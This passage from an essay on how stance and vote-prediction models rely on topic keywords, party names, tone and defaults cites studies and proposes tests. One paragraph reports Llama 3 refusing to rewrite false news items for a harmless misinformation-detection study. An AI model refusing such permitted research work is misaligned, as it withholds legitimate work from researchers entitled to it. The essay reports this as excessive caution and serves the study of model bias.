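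Four years later, in *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025) ran a larger study of this kind on 17 datasets. They deleted punctuation and function words, including "because" and "therefore", which removed about half of each sentence. A model that recognized arguments by their structure should have done much worse after this change. When they trained BERT on one dataset and tested it on the others, its average F1 fell only from 0.58 to 0.56, and a similar model, RoBERTa, stayed at 0.57.

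This comparison is weaker than it looks because the data had equal numbers of arguments and other sentences, so random guessing would score about 0.50 and the models' scores had little room to fall. The results within single datasets are more informative. On medical abstracts, the best score fell only from 0.89 to 0.87 after the deletion. On a dataset that had defined arguments by words like "so", "if" and "but", it fell from 0.96 to 0.59. Evidently these models can use function words when the labels depend on them, but in most of the datasets the content words were enough.

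Detecting an argument is a different task from identifying which side it takes. *Is Stance Detection Topic-Independent and Cross-topic Generalizable?* (Reuver, Verberne and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence from this period on the second task. It used the same eight topics and again held out one at a time. BERT's average F1 was 0.62, but results varied widely between topics. On the minimum wage, the model labelled 60% of the arguments on each side correctly. On abortion, it labelled only 33% of the arguments in favor correctly and called 44% of them "against".

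Stance classifiers likely make some errors on new topics because the same words support different sides in different debates. Reuver and colleagues point to arguments that innocent people will die, which typically favor gun control but oppose abortion and the death penalty. A model that learned from the gun debate to read such arguments as support would misread them in the abortion debate. They also found that the model sometimes confused the topic with something related to it, such as when it read arguments against gun violence as opposition to gun control. This mistake about the target needn't involve a learned association with a keyword. They did not change individual words to test which explanation holds, and they present reliance on topic-specific words as a hypothesis.

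In toxic comment detection, the misleading words are often names for groups of people. Terms such as "gay" and "Muslim" are common in abuse, so a classifier trained on online comments may give them a positive weight for "toxic" and flag a harmless sentence like "I am a gay man". The mechanism is the same as with "climate" and "for", but here the errors harm the people the filter is supposed to protect.

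### Immigration speeches in the Austrian parliament

In *Analysing Austrian Parliamentary Speeches by Predicting Party Affiliations*, Sulollari, Karan and Roth (2026) used 88,219 speeches from 1996 to 2018 to predict speakers' parties. Their early experiments used a classifier based on word frequencies. When they read the speeches it misclassified, they found that it assigned speeches by a Social Democrat to right-wing parties if they mentioned "immigration", even when the speeches were positive about immigration.

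Sulollari and colleagues do not say how many such errors they found. The errors presumably occur because right-wing parties bring up immigration more often than other parties. If so, the classifier learned which parties talk about immigration rather than what they say about it.

When a classifier predicts a politician's party, relying on topic words is a somewhat different error from assigning the wrong stance. If an unknown politician mentions immigration and nothing more, a right-wing party may well be the best guess. But if someone treats the predicted party as a sign of the politician's views on immigration, politicians who defend immigration will be counted among its critics.

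The researchers then used a German version of BERT. After they averaged the predictions over all of a politician's speeches, F1 was 0.89 for the Social Democrats and 0.85 for the Greens, compared with 0.78 and 0.72 for the word-frequency model. It barely changed for the right-wing Freedom Party (0.88 compared with 0.87). This would fit with BERT mistaking fewer left-wing politicians for right-wing ones, but Sulollari and colleagues don't report whether the immigration errors disappeared.

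### What changes without training examples

The word-frequency model learned its association from the Austrian speeches. A zero-shot language model has no such training set, so if it associates "climate" with "for", the association must come from its pretraining on a huge collection of text or from the later tuning that taught it to follow instructions and give acceptable replies. If the researcher adds solved examples to the prompt, the association could also come from those.

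In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word of a text. If people who call climate change a grave danger usually go on to back climate laws, a model trained on many such texts will predict "for" as a likely continuation. A supervised classifier learns similar associations, but a language model's depend on the balance of its pretraining text. A researcher can't remove them by collecting a better-balanced set of speeches to label, because the model doesn't train on those speeches.

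Pretraining text also contains many concessions, negations and changes of mind, so a large model has far more opportunity to learn how people express opposition than a classifier that sees 15 opposing tweets. Researchers therefore need to measure whether a large model's predictions depend more or less on topic words, and the answer may differ between models.

In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of model on misinformation. They had a language model rewrite true and false items in different styles, for example with simple or complex words. In the training data one style went with true items and the other with false ones, and in the test data they reversed the pairing. DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, had an average accuracy of 80.2% on the original items but only 6.4% when the word-choice pairing was reversed, because it had learned to classify almost entirely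 by style. The accuracy of two prompted models barely changed, going from 53.9% to 54.3% for Mistral and from 58.8% to 56.9% for Llama 3.

The prompted models could not have learned the pairing of topics with labels, because they were not given the training data. But their accuracy was low to begin with, so the experiment doesn't show that they understood the items better. The pairing was also artificially strong. When Wan and colleagues instead reversed the link between the items' existing topics and their labels, DeBERTa lost accuracy on 12 of 16 datasets, but in most cases the drop was much smaller.

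Later tuning can create new associations, and refusals are the most familiar example. If developers train a model to refuse requests about killing, it might also refuse to explain how to "kill" a frozen computer program. Wan and colleagues ran into a related problem in 2025 when they asked Llama 3 to rewrite news items in the style of a young, old, male or female writer, in order to test misinformation detectors. The model frequently refused to rewrite the false items, in one case replying "I cannot rewrite the passage as it contains misinformation". They suspect that tuning on human feedback caused the refusals. This is evidence of excessive caution, not of a reaction to a single word, because the purpose was harmless but the model was right about the passage. To show that a word triggers refusals, researchers would have to compare the request to "kill" the program with an otherwise identical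 request to "close" it.

Examples in the prompt can reduce or increase a model's bias. Li and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, both now several generations old, on the SemEval tweets and two other datasets. For each target, they computed the share of "favor", "against" and neutral texts that the model labelled correctly. Their index of target bias measures how far these three shares differ, averaged over all targets. On the SemEval tweets, four solved examples with written reasoning lowered the index from 22.6 to 13.5 for GPT-3.5 but raised it from 17.6 to 27.6 for Llama 2.

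The index is hard to interpret because a model that misses neutral texts on every target also scores high, even if the target doesn't affect its predictions. Li and colleagues do show separately that the models' leanings varied by target. The examples included reasoning, so it is also unclear whether their labels, their topics or the reasoning caused the change.

### Sentiment toward a topic

More recently, *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (Chatterjee, 2026) examined human and zero-shot model ratings of 9,830 news articles from AllSides, an American organization whose experts rate articles as left, center or right. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 rated the same articles given only an instruction. Chatterjee compared how strongly the human and model ratings depended on an article's sentiment toward particular topics, such as Donald Trump or healthcare.

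Chatterjee coded the ratings as 0 for left, 1 for center and 2 for right, and estimated how far a rating moves when sentiment toward a topic rises by one standard deviation, adjusting for which topics the article covers and its sentiment toward the others. More favorable coverage of Trump moved the experts' ratings to the right by 0.043 of a category and Llama's by 0.106, about two and a half times as much. Across the topics with clear effects, the effect on the zero-shot models' ratings was usually in the same direction as for the experts, but roughly two to three times as large. A version of GPT-4o-mini trained on human ratings came close to the experts' figure for Trump, at 0.045.

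Sentiment toward a topic differs from a mere mention of it. Articles that praise Trump and articles that attack him both contain his name, so a model that responded only to the name would treat them alike. The models in this study instead moved them too far apart. Praise of a politician is evidence of an article's leaning, but the models gave it too much weight. Chatterjee compares only articles that discuss the topic, so the design can't show the effect of a topic word's presence alone.

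One result looks more like a shortcut. For a group of election and campaign topics, sentiment had a detectable effect on the zero-shot ratings but not on the experts' ratings. Chatterjee suggests that the models may have responded to surface cues in election coverage that correlate with one side. This result is also about sentiment, and the study doesn't identify the cues.

The sentiment scores are another weak point, because Llama produced them and nobody checked them against human readers. The same Llama error may affect both an article's sentiment score and its ideology rating, which would make the two look more closely connected than they are. Such errors can't fully explain the inflated effects, because GPT-4o-mini's ratings showed them too. The data are also observational, and the analysis doesn't account for which outlet published an article.

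Researchers who use such labels risk exaggerating their findings. Someone who used Llama's labels to study how coverage of Trump relates to an article's leaning would get the direction of the relationship right, but would report an effect more than twice as large as they would find with the experts' labels.

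## Other explanations for the same wrong answer

Suppose a member of the European Parliament speaks in the debate on the Parliament's annual human rights report and then votes against it, but a model given the speech predicts "For". Votes against the report are fairly common. HowTheyVote.eu's *Human rights and democracy in the world* lists 421 votes for the 2025 report, 120 against and 108 abstentions. For the 2024 report, the site lists 390 for, 116 against and 126 abstentions.

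The words "human rights" may have triggered the prediction, but several other causes could produce the same error. Telling them apart requires many speeches, because each cause would produce a different pattern of errors.

### A vote that doesn't match the speech

The model may have understood the speech correctly and still predicted the wrong vote, because members sometimes vote against a text whose aims they share. In The Irish Times' *Irish MEPs reflect on rejection of key vote on solidarity with Ukraine*, members who had voted against or abstained on a resolution condemning Russian aggression said they had hoped to calm the situation. One of them, Luke "Ming" Flanagan, said that a vote in favor hadn't seemed likely to help at the time. A member with reasons like these could express sympathy for Ukraine throughout a speech and still vote against the resolution.

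Party pressure also makes votes differ from speeches. In *Voting Procedures and Parliamentary Representation in the European Parliament*, Trumm surveyed members and found that they were more likely to put their national party before their European group when the Parliament didn't record votes by name. Datasets like EuroParlVote contain only recorded votes, where the group's line has more influence. In *Estimating Intra-Party Preferences*, Schwarz, Traber and Benoit (2017) found more disagreement within Swiss parties in speeches than in roll-call votes.

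A dataset can also attach the wrong vote to a speech. One amendment to the 2024 human rights report got 137 votes for and 395 against, according to HowTheyVote.eu. A member who supported the report could have voted against that amendment, and a dataset that used the amendment vote would then label their supportive speech "against". *ParlVote* (Abercrombie and Batista-Navarro, 2020), a collection of 34,010 British speeches, avoids this by including only debates with exactly one motion and one vote.

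The best evidence on how votes differ from what readers perceive comes from an earlier British dataset of 1,251 speeches, each with both a vote and a label from a human reader. Abercrombie and Batista-Navarro, in *‘Aye’ or ‘No’?*, trained the same neural network to predict either label:

| Information given to the network | Accuracy on votes | Accuracy on readers' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the speech | 65.3% | 67.3% |
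| Speech, speaker's party, debate and proposer's party | 93.0% | 88.2% |
| Speaker's party, debate and proposer's party, without the speech | 92.9% | 88.4% |

The text predicts the readers' labels slightly better, while party information predicts the votes better. Once the network had the party information, the speech added almost nothing. This makes sense if most members vote with their party, because the network could learn how a party voted in a debate from other speeches in the same debate. (As *Language Models Learn Metadata* (2024) points out, splitting the data by date prevents this leak.)

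It's less clear how often the two labels conflict. *A Sentiment-labelled Corpus of Hansard Parliamentary Debate Speeches* (2018) states that they "differ somewhat", but Abercrombie and Batista-Navarro later justified using votes by saying that they closely reflect readers' judgments. Even a low rate of conflict would matter. GPT-4o wrongly predicted "For" on about 21% of the Against votes in EuroParlVote. If readers would call 5% of the corresponding speeches supportive, a model that labelled stance perfectly would still appear to get that 5% wrong, which is almost a quarter of GPT-4o's error rate.

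If the vote is the problem, the errors should disappear when researchers score the same predictions against stance labels from people.

### How to get stance labels from people

Readers need the text of the motion as well as the speech. They should not see the vote, the speaker's name or party, or the model's prediction. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024) reanalyzes an experiment in which party names changed how human coders labelled identical statements. Seeing a prediction could influence readers in a similar way. In *Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026), two people independently judged each of a model's stance labels, and a third settled disagreements. But they could see the model's label, which may have made them more willing to accept it.

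Three readers per speech is reasonable, with each choosing "for", "against", "mixed" or "no clear stance". *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) used three crowdworkers to judge whether each of 1,000 arguments from a British television debate program was political, and took the majority answer. For the harder task of judging which of two arguments was further left or right, it used only arguments that all three crowdworkers had called political.

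The usual measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

Vallejo Vera and Driggers follow the common convention of treating an alpha of 0.8 or more as satisfactory and one below 0.67 as poor. Suppose that 70% of the labels are "for" and 30% are "against", and that pairs of readers disagree on 10% of speeches. Chance would produce disagreement on 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%, so alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.42, or about 0.76. If 95% of the labels were "for", chance disagreement would be only 9.5%, and the same 10% would give an alpha slightly below zero. A sample therefore needs plenty of opposing speeches, or the readers' agreement will be little evidence of whether they can recognize opposition.

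When readers disagree, researchers should keep all of their labels. *The multilingual sentiment dataset of parliamentary debates ParlaSent 1.0* does this by storing both annotators' labels next to the one they agreed on. Researchers should first count keyword errors on speeches that all three readers labelled "against". If two readers chose "against" and one chose "for", a model that outputs "for" gives the same label as one of them, so its answer is not strong evidence of a shortcut.

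Researchers should report the disputed speeches separately rather than delete them. These speeches are probably harder than average, so accuracy on the rest would overstate how well the model does on the whole collection. A speech that all three readers put under "no clear stance" doesn't count as disputed, because the readers agree and that label is correct.

The sample should also include predictions that match the vote. If readers check only the apparent errors, their corrections can raise the model's score but never lower it. They would also miss speeches that oppose a report the speaker voted for, where a keyword-triggered "For" counts as correct.

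Speakers' own statements are another source of labels. In *Legislators sentiment analysis supervised by legislators* (2025), Matsuo and Fukumoto warn that even expert coders make subjective choices and often agree poorly, and they use the legislators' own declared positions instead. Members of the European Parliament can explain their votes aloud or in writing, and the European Parliament's *Verbatim report of proceedings* (2015) includes such explanations for that year's human rights report. These explanations could show whether a member objected to the report's content or voted against it for tactical reasons. However, not every member gives one, and a member may justify a vote differently afterward than in the debate.

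### A general default to "For"

A model may default to "For" whenever it doesn't identify the speaker's position. GPT-4o made extra "For" errors on translated speeches, and some models voted for nearly every proposal when given no description of the member. Both results suggest such a default.

A default predicts errors on every subject, so opposing speeches about, say, fisheries can serve as a control. But the comparison can mislead if the human rights speeches are less clear. Suppose that a model outputs "for" on 5% of clear opposing speeches and 40% of vague ones, whatever their subject. If 60% of the opposing human rights speeches are vague, it will get

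0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 5% = 26%

of them wrong. If only 20% of the opposing fisheries speeches are vague, it will get 12% of those wrong. The 14-point gap looks like a keyword effect, but the model treats both subjects the same.

So researchers should compare speeches of similar clarity. One group could be speeches in which the member announces a vote against, and another those in which all three readers inferred opposition without an announcement. If the gap remains within each group, a general default is a much less likely explanation.

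A model's default answer isn't always support, so the direction of the default also needs measuring. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models in English, German and Polish and found that they leaned toward answering "no", whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), three small models labelling tweets about abortion leaned toward "none".

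A researcher can distinguish a preference for a word from a preference for a position by asking "Does the speaker support the report?" and, in a separate session, "Does the speaker oppose the report?" A model biased toward the word "no" will lean toward "against" on the first question and "for" on the second, while a model biased toward judging speakers supportive will lean toward "for" on both.

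### The model's own political leaning

The model may favor the human rights report and give its own opinion instead of the speaker's. The EuroParlVote prompt may have encouraged this, because its instructions were to act as a member and state "your voting position".

Several studies measure models' own leanings. In the most relevant one, Chen, Elderson Nosti and colleagues had models vote on 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish parliamentary motions. The models received only the part of each motion that proposed an action, without a speech. In all three countries, the models agreed most often with left-wing parties and least often with right-wing conservative and far-right parties.

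Chen and colleagues also estimated the models' political positions. They fitted a regression that predicts a party's position in an expert survey from its votes, then applied it to the models' votes. The Dutch result is more centrist than the paper's summary suggests. On scales from 0 to 10, the models scored about 4 to 6 on economics and 5 to 6 on social and cultural issues, where the progressive parties scored about 1 to 2. A default of voting for most motions could also affect the agreement rates, since the model would tend to agree with parties that do the same.

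Those models were small or are now old, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2. Somewhat newer models seem to lean similarly. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) placed the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families on the libertarian left of a political questionnaire, and found that instructing them to answer as centrists hardly changed their answers. However, questionnaires are weak evidence of a political lean. *MillStone* (2025) reports that earlier quiz studies generally found a center-left lean, but that other researchers found serious methodological problems in those studies.

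Osman and colleagues asked nine models whether they supported each of 4,600 real posts by politicians from 23 countries. Most models supported posts from Ukrainian political groups and opposed those from Russia's ruling party. But a model's position on a post could change with the wording of the prompt, so the researchers excluded cases where its answers conflicted.

None of these measurements shows that a model's opinions affect how it labels someone else's speech. If they do, the errors should depend on the proposal. The model should wrongly output "for" when a speaker opposes a proposal the model would support, and wrongly output "against" when a speaker supports a proposal the model would reject.

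To test whether the model's own opinion causes the error, researchers can first collect its vote on each proposal without a speech. The most useful proposals contain the keyword but are ones the model votes against, such as a bill to postpone climate targets. When a speaker opposes that bill, a reaction to "climate" would push the model toward "for", while its own opinion would push it toward "against", the correct answer. When the model supports a proposal, both causes push it toward "for", so speeches on that proposal can't distinguish them. This is common, especially because a keyword may also affect the model's own vote.

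A single left-right score probably isn't enough to predict these errors. *Position Taking in European Parliament Speeches* (2009) found that the speeches reflect divisions over European integration and between countries more than a left-right divide. A member may reject a human rights report because it gives EU institutions a larger role, and knowing that a model generally leans left is little help in predicting how it will treat that argument.

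Comparing several models doesn't remove the problem either. *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (2026) notes that models often share political tendencies. Five models that all label a speech "for" may be making the same mistake for the same reason.

### Tone and the direction of the motion

A model that treats a positive tone as support could output "for" because the speaker praised human rights defenders and thanked the report's author. It should also output "against" for supportive speeches that sound angry.

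Tone is unlikely to explain most wrong "For" predictions in parliamentary debates, because the speeches tend to be negative. *Affective Polarization across European Parliaments* (2025) found that the median tone was more negative than neutral in all six national parliaments it examined, and that opposition speeches were more negative than those of governing parties. If debates in the European Parliament are similar, a model that relied on tone would produce more wrong "Against" predictions than wrong "For" ones. Speeches about human rights often describe torture and repression, which should push such a model further toward "Against". In EuroParlVote, GPT-4o instead made about twice as many wrong "For" predictions as wrong "Against" ones.

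Li and colleagues proposed a way to measure the influence of tone. They sort texts by sentiment and, within each group, compute the recall for each stance label, meaning the share of texts with that label that the model finds. They then take the standard deviation of the recalls:

RStd = √[(1/K) Σ (rᵢ − r̄)²],

where K is the number of stance labels, rᵢ is the recall for label i, and r̄ is the average recall. The sentiment bias index is the average RStd over the positive, neutral and negative groups. Their target bias index uses the same formula but groups texts by target.

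Take two invented models, two stance labels and, for simplicity, only two sentiment groups:

| | Positive texts: recall for "for" / "against" | Negative texts: recall for "for" / "against" | Sentiment bias index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on tone | 90% / 50% | 50% / 90% | 20 |
| Defaults to "for" | 90% / 50% | 90% / 50% | 20 |

In every group, the average recall is 70% and each recall is 20 points away from it, so RStd is 20. RStd is the same for both models, although only one of them relies on tone, because a standard deviation doesn't show which label has the higher recall. Subtracting the recall for "against" from the recall for "for" does show this. The difference is +40 in one group and −40 in the other for the model that relies on tone, and +40 in both groups for the model with a default.

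The target bias index has the same weakness. Suppose a keyword causes a model to have 90% recall on "for" and 50% on "against" in climate speeches, while both are 70% in fisheries speeches. RStd is 20 for climate and zero for fisheries, so the index, their average, is 10. A model that defaults to "for" on both subjects, with the same 90% and 50% recall on each, scores 20. Researchers who relied on the index would conclude that the keyword-triggered model was less biased by target.

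The published results come from older models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. On the SemEval tweets, the sentiment bias index was 27.1 for GPT-3.5 and 17.8 for Llama 2. Their results on P-Stance, a dataset of tweets about Joe Biden, Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump, are easier to interpret because it has only two stance labels, so RStd is half the difference between the two recalls. GPT-3.5's sentiment index of 23.7 therefore means that the recalls differ by an average of about 47 points within sentiment groups, while its target index of 5.4 means that they differ by only about 11 points within targets.

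A general default would have produced large differences in both, so tone, or something that goes with it, probably had a real effect on GPT-3.5. Li and colleagues also found that the models leaned toward support on positive texts and toward opposition on negative ones. Some of the difference may come from difficulty, though. A supportive tweet with a negative tone is often more indirect than a cheerful one, and people might misread it more often too.

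The effect of tone also depends on what the motion does. *Get out the vote*, an early study of debates in the US Congress, gives the example of a speech that describes the American flag as deeply inspirational. Such a speech supports a bill to ban flag burning but may oppose a bill to repeal the ban. A negative statement can likewise support a motion. In a British debate on a motion to revoke some corporation tax regulations, one speaker argued for the motion by saying, "I do not support the regulations".

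A model can make this mistake without relying on tone or a keyword if it lacks information about what the motion would do. When Abercrombie and Batista-Navarro classified speeches on government motions separately from speeches on other parties' motions, the accuracy of their text-based vote predictions rose from 65.3% to 72.9%. In *ParlVote*, adding the text of the motion raised the accuracy of a BERT-based classifier from 60.6% to 67.3%. The models in EuroParlVote were given only the title of the debate. Rerunning them with the full text of the motion would show how many of their errors came from missing information about it.

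### Knowledge of the speaker or party

The model may recognize the speaker, or the speech may mention the speaker's party. If that party usually supports human rights reports, the model might predict "For" without giving much weight to what this member says. The errors should then be concentrated among members who disagree with their party.

Vallejo Vera and Driggers directly tested whether party names influence how models label political statements. They took 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos and made five versions of each. One version named no party, and the others added the Greens, the Social Democrats, the center-right People's Party or the far-right Freedom Party. For example, "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" became "We Greens stand for a modern and objective immigration policy." Four models that are now old, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o,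 Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, labelled each version as positive, negative or neutral toward immigration.

Naming the Greens raised the probability of a "positive" label by 13.9 percentage points, and naming the Social Democrats raised it by 6.7 points. Naming the Freedom Party raised the probability of a "negative" label by 17.2 points.

The paper also gives a larger figure for the Greens, 45.6 points, from a statistical model that accounts for differences between statements. Its coefficients imply that the party name raises the probability of "positive" from about 14% to 60% for a statement of average leaning. The 13.9-point figure is closer to the average change, from about 42% to 56%, across a collection that includes many statements so clear that a party name hardly matters. The smaller figure is therefore the better estimate of how party names would affect the share of "positive" labels in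 a collection. In the original experiment with human coders, the corresponding effect for the Greens was 22 points, about half the language models' 45.6.

Using the party name is sometimes reasonable. "A modern and objective immigration policy" could mean almost anything, and knowing who wrote it helps a reader guess what they meant. But if the task is to label only the position the text expresses, changing the party name shouldn't change the label.

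Chen and colleagues ran a related test on models' own votes by attributing the same motion to different parties. Their Entity Bias Index is the percentage of motions on which adding a party name switches the model's vote to "for", minus the percentage on which it switches the vote to "against". Most models became less supportive when a motion was attributed to a right-wing party. Opposite switches cancel out, so the index can be zero even when many votes change.

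The best evidence on current models concerns famous people. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) wrote short texts about ordinary people and named those people after 995 public figures. They ran the same texts with control names, including invented ones and ones that shared only a first name or surname with the public figure. The models had to label the person's occupation, age group, country and gender from the text alone, and could answer "cannot determine". Except for gender, which first names often reveal, any difference between the labels for a famous name and an invented one would come from what the model had learned about the famous person.

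Under the standard instructions, none of the three models (Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna) chose the label that fit a famous person when the text contradicted what the model had learned about that person. This held even when the text only implied the facts, for instance by giving a birth year or describing someone's work. The models made some errors on those texts, but the wrong labels didn't match the famous person.

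The results changed when the text gave no relevant information. GPT-5.6 Luna labelled Sheryl Crow's occupation as entertainment from a sentence about her long walks and vegetable garden. Compared with invented names, famous names increased how often it gave the remembered occupation by 17.0 percentage points, the remembered age group by 14.9 points and the remembered country by 6.8 points. For politicians, the effect on occupation was 23.6 points. Claude and Gemini always answered "cannot determine" for these three attributes.

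Almost all of GPT-5.6 Luna's unsupported labels (98.6%) were true of the famous person, so checking them against outside records would not reveal the problem. Checking stance labels against votes has the same weakness. If a model has learned how a party usually votes and labels a vague speech accordingly, the label will often match the vote even though the speech doesn't support it.

Pressure to answer increased the occupation effect. A warning that the project would remove annotators with low accuracy raised it by 8.7 points, and a bonus for specific answers raised it by 12.4. EuroParlVote allowed only "For" or "Against", so models had to choose a side even when a speech gave little evidence for either.

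These results suggest that current models are less likely to override a stated position than to fill in a missing one. They also give some reason to expect models to follow a position that a speech only implies, since all three models followed implied facts over their memory. But Wang and Song didn't test stance, and working out someone's age from a birth year is much easier than recognizing opposition in a speech that praises a report's aims and then lists its costs. If a model misses the implied opposition, it may treat the speech as giving no position and fill the gap from memory.

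The audit also tested knowledge of particular people rather than associations with words like "human rights". A model that doesn't use background information about a celebrity could still associate those words with a supportive stance. Testing for that association would require the same design with stance as the label and topic words in place of names.

### How to tell the causes apart

Several of these causes can affect the same prediction. For example, a party name may matter only when a speech is vague, and a keyword only when the model lacks information about what the motion would do. Each comparison below changes or controls for one cause, so researchers can estimate how many errors it accounts for.

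| Cause | Where the errors should appear | Comparison that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Topic keyword | Opposing speeches that contain the keyword, more than equally clear ones that don't | The same speech with the keyword replaced |
| Vote differs from stance | Speeches that readers label as supportive although the vote was against | The same predictions scored against readers' labels |
| General default to "for" | Opposing speeches on every subject, especially vague ones | Speeches with and without the keyword, matched for clarity, with the question asked in both directions |
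| Model's own leaning | Speeches against proposals that the model supports, and speeches for proposals that it rejects | Proposals that contain the keyword but that the model votes against |
| Tone | Opposing speeches that sound positive, and supportive ones that sound negative | Speeches with the same topic and stance but a different tone |
| Misunderstood motion | Speeches on motions to repeal, postpone or reject something | The same speech with and without the full text of the motion |
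| Knowledge of the speaker or party | Speeches by members who disagree with their party, especially vague ones | The same speech with the real name and party, with invented ones, and with none |

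## Testing on existing texts by removing input and sorting errors

A researcher who already has labelled texts can run two tests for keyword errors without writing new texts. An input-removal test runs the model again on only part of the input. An error-sorting test leaves the texts unchanged and compares the model's mistakes on opposing texts that contain the keywords with its mistakes on those that don't. Neither test can prove that a word caused a mistake, but both take little work and can show whether it is worth rewriting texts to find out.

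### How to remove input

The researcher keeps the model, the instructions and the set of texts fixed, and changes only what the model receives about each text. In the table, "high" means clearly better than always giving the same answer.

| What the model receives | What a high accuracy means | What a low accuracy means |
|---|---|---|
| Topic only, such as the title of the debate | The topic partly predicts the label, so accuracy on full texts overstates how well the model reads | The topic isn't enough by itself, but may still influence the model when the text is there |
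| Metadata only, such as the speaker's party | A model that also gets the metadata in normal use may be labelling parties, not texts | The model can't get its answers from the metadata alone |
| Keywords only | The keywords can replace much of the text | The keywords aren't enough by themselves |
| Text without its keywords | The model can manage without the keywords, but may still follow them when they are there | The model needs the keywords, or the gaps make the text hard to follow |
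| Text with its words shuffled | The model can manage without word order, or can reconstruct it | The model needs word order, or handles garbled text badly |

On balanced data, a constant rule that always outputs "For" has an accuracy of 50%. With *N* texts on each side, its F1 for "For" is

2*N* / (2*N* + *N*) = 2/3,

or 66.7%, and its F1 for "Against" is zero. An F1 of 66.7% can look like moderate success to someone who doesn't know that a program can reach it without any input.

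The test measures different things depending on whether the researcher trains a new model. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the usual procedure for supervised classifiers, which is to cut every training and test example down to one chosen part of the input, train a new model from scratch, and test it. This measures how much a model could learn from that part of the data. Running an instructed model on the same reduced input measures only what that model does with it. If the instructed model does badly on debate titles, a classifier trained on titles might still do well, for example by learning which kinds of motion tend to divide the Parliament.

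### EuroParlVote without the speeches

Yang and colleagues ran an input-removal test on EuroParlVote in which they gave LLaMA-3.2 and GPT-4o the debate topic and the speaker's gender but not the speech.

| | Accuracy | F1 for "For" | F1 for "Against" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 without speeches | 50.12% | 66.61% | 0.87% |
| GPT-4o without speeches | 50.39% | 68.67% | 3.03% |
| Always "For" | 50.00% | 66.67% | 0% |

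Both models behaved almost exactly like the constant rule. GPT-4o's three figures don't quite fit together, however. An accuracy of 50.39% on 1,548 speeches means 780 correct predictions and 768 errors. With that many errors, an F1 of 3.03% for "Against" means that GPT-4o correctly predicted 12 Against votes. The other 768 correct predictions must then be For votes, which gives

F1 for "For" = (2 × 768) / (2 × 768 + 768) = 66.67%.

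The printed 68.67% is probably a typing error. On these numbers, GPT-4o predicted "Against" for only 18 of the 1,548 speeches.

With the speeches and the speaker's gender, GPT-4o's accuracy was 83.85% and LLaMA-3.2's was 66.47%. The speeches therefore made a large difference, so the results can't come from the debate topic and gender alone. Yang and colleagues also conclude that the models don't simply rely on assumptions about political groups, but the run can't show this because the models received no group information that the researchers could test by itself.

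The run also doesn't show that the models use the speaker's argument, because removing the speeches also removed the topic keywords, the tone, and any mention of the speaker's party. Suppose a model predicts "For" when a speech mentions human rights and "Against" when it mentions national sovereignty. If those words correlate with the votes, this model would also do much better with the speeches than without them. To separate the argument from the vocabulary, the researchers would have needed intermediate runs, such as one with only the keywords from each speech and one with everything except the keywords.

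The topic could still influence the predictions despite the low accuracy. The models predicted "For" on nearly every topic, so their answers can't show whether "climate" pushes them further toward "For" than "fisheries" does. Comparing the models' confidence scores across topics might reveal a difference.

A feature can also predict the label only in combination with another. Feng and colleagues showed this with an artificial dataset for natural language inference. They put one code word in each of the two sentences and chose the words so that only the pair revealed the label. A model given one sentence could therefore do no better than chance, even though a model given both could get every label right from the code words alone.

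They found a milder version in real data. A BERT classifier that saw only the second sentence was right 70.1% of the time. Adding one word, the last noun of the first sentence, raised its accuracy to 74.6%, although that noun looks useless to a person. Parliamentary debates could contain similar combinations. For instance, "ambition" might go with support in debates on research funding but with opposition in debates on climate targets, where critics often complain of too little ambition. A model that had learned both associations could predict poorly from the title alone or the keyword alone, and still classify the whole speech without using its argument.

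### What topic and party predict by themselves

EuroParlVote's balanced test set hides how much a topic can reveal in other data. In the SemEval tweets, most of the tweets about each target take the same side. Yuan, Zhao and Qin (2022), in *Debiasing Stance Detection Models with Counterfactual Reasoning and Adversarial Bias Learning*, report that a rule which gives every tweet the most common label for its target scores about 67% on the test set. The rule never looks at the tweet. A BERT classifier that saw the tweet and the target scored 69.21, and one that saw only the tweet scored 67.84. (The scoring is the same as in the SemEval competition.)

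BERT's score of 69.21 barely beats the target-only rule, which gives every tweet the majority stance on its target, so the score alone is weak evidence that BERT learned to recognize stance. But similar scores don't mean that BERT follows the same rule. The rule gets every tweet wrong that disagrees with the majority, while BERT may get some of those right and make other mistakes instead.

Yuan and colleagues' other test sets show that models with similar scores on one test set can differ widely on another. On tweets about Donald Trump, who was not among the training targets, the version of BERT without the target scored 11.42 and the version with it scored 28.12. Both scores are poor, but the gap is almost 17 points, compared with less than 1.5 on the original test set. The target did little to help the model predict labels in the original data, so removing it made little difference there.

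Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether a model that could ignore part of its input actually does so. Their RoBERTa classifier labelled 91% of sentence pairs correctly, and a version that saw only one sentence of each pair labelled 70% correctly. The full model could therefore have ignored the other sentence in many cases. To find out whether it did, they took 300 pairs that a simple model had labelled correctly and edited the other sentence so that the correct label changed.

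The full model was right on 76% to 90% of the edited pairs for five of the six kinds of label change, and on 42% for the sixth, so it mostly used the sentence it could have ignored. Similarly, a high score for a topic-only rule is a reason to test a stance model further, but doesn't show that the model labels topics.

Party membership can predict votes even better than topic predicts stance. *Language Models Learn Metadata* compares the two kinds of information on 33,311 speeches from the British Parliament. Its metadata-only model estimates

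P(vote for, given the speaker's party and the proposer's party)

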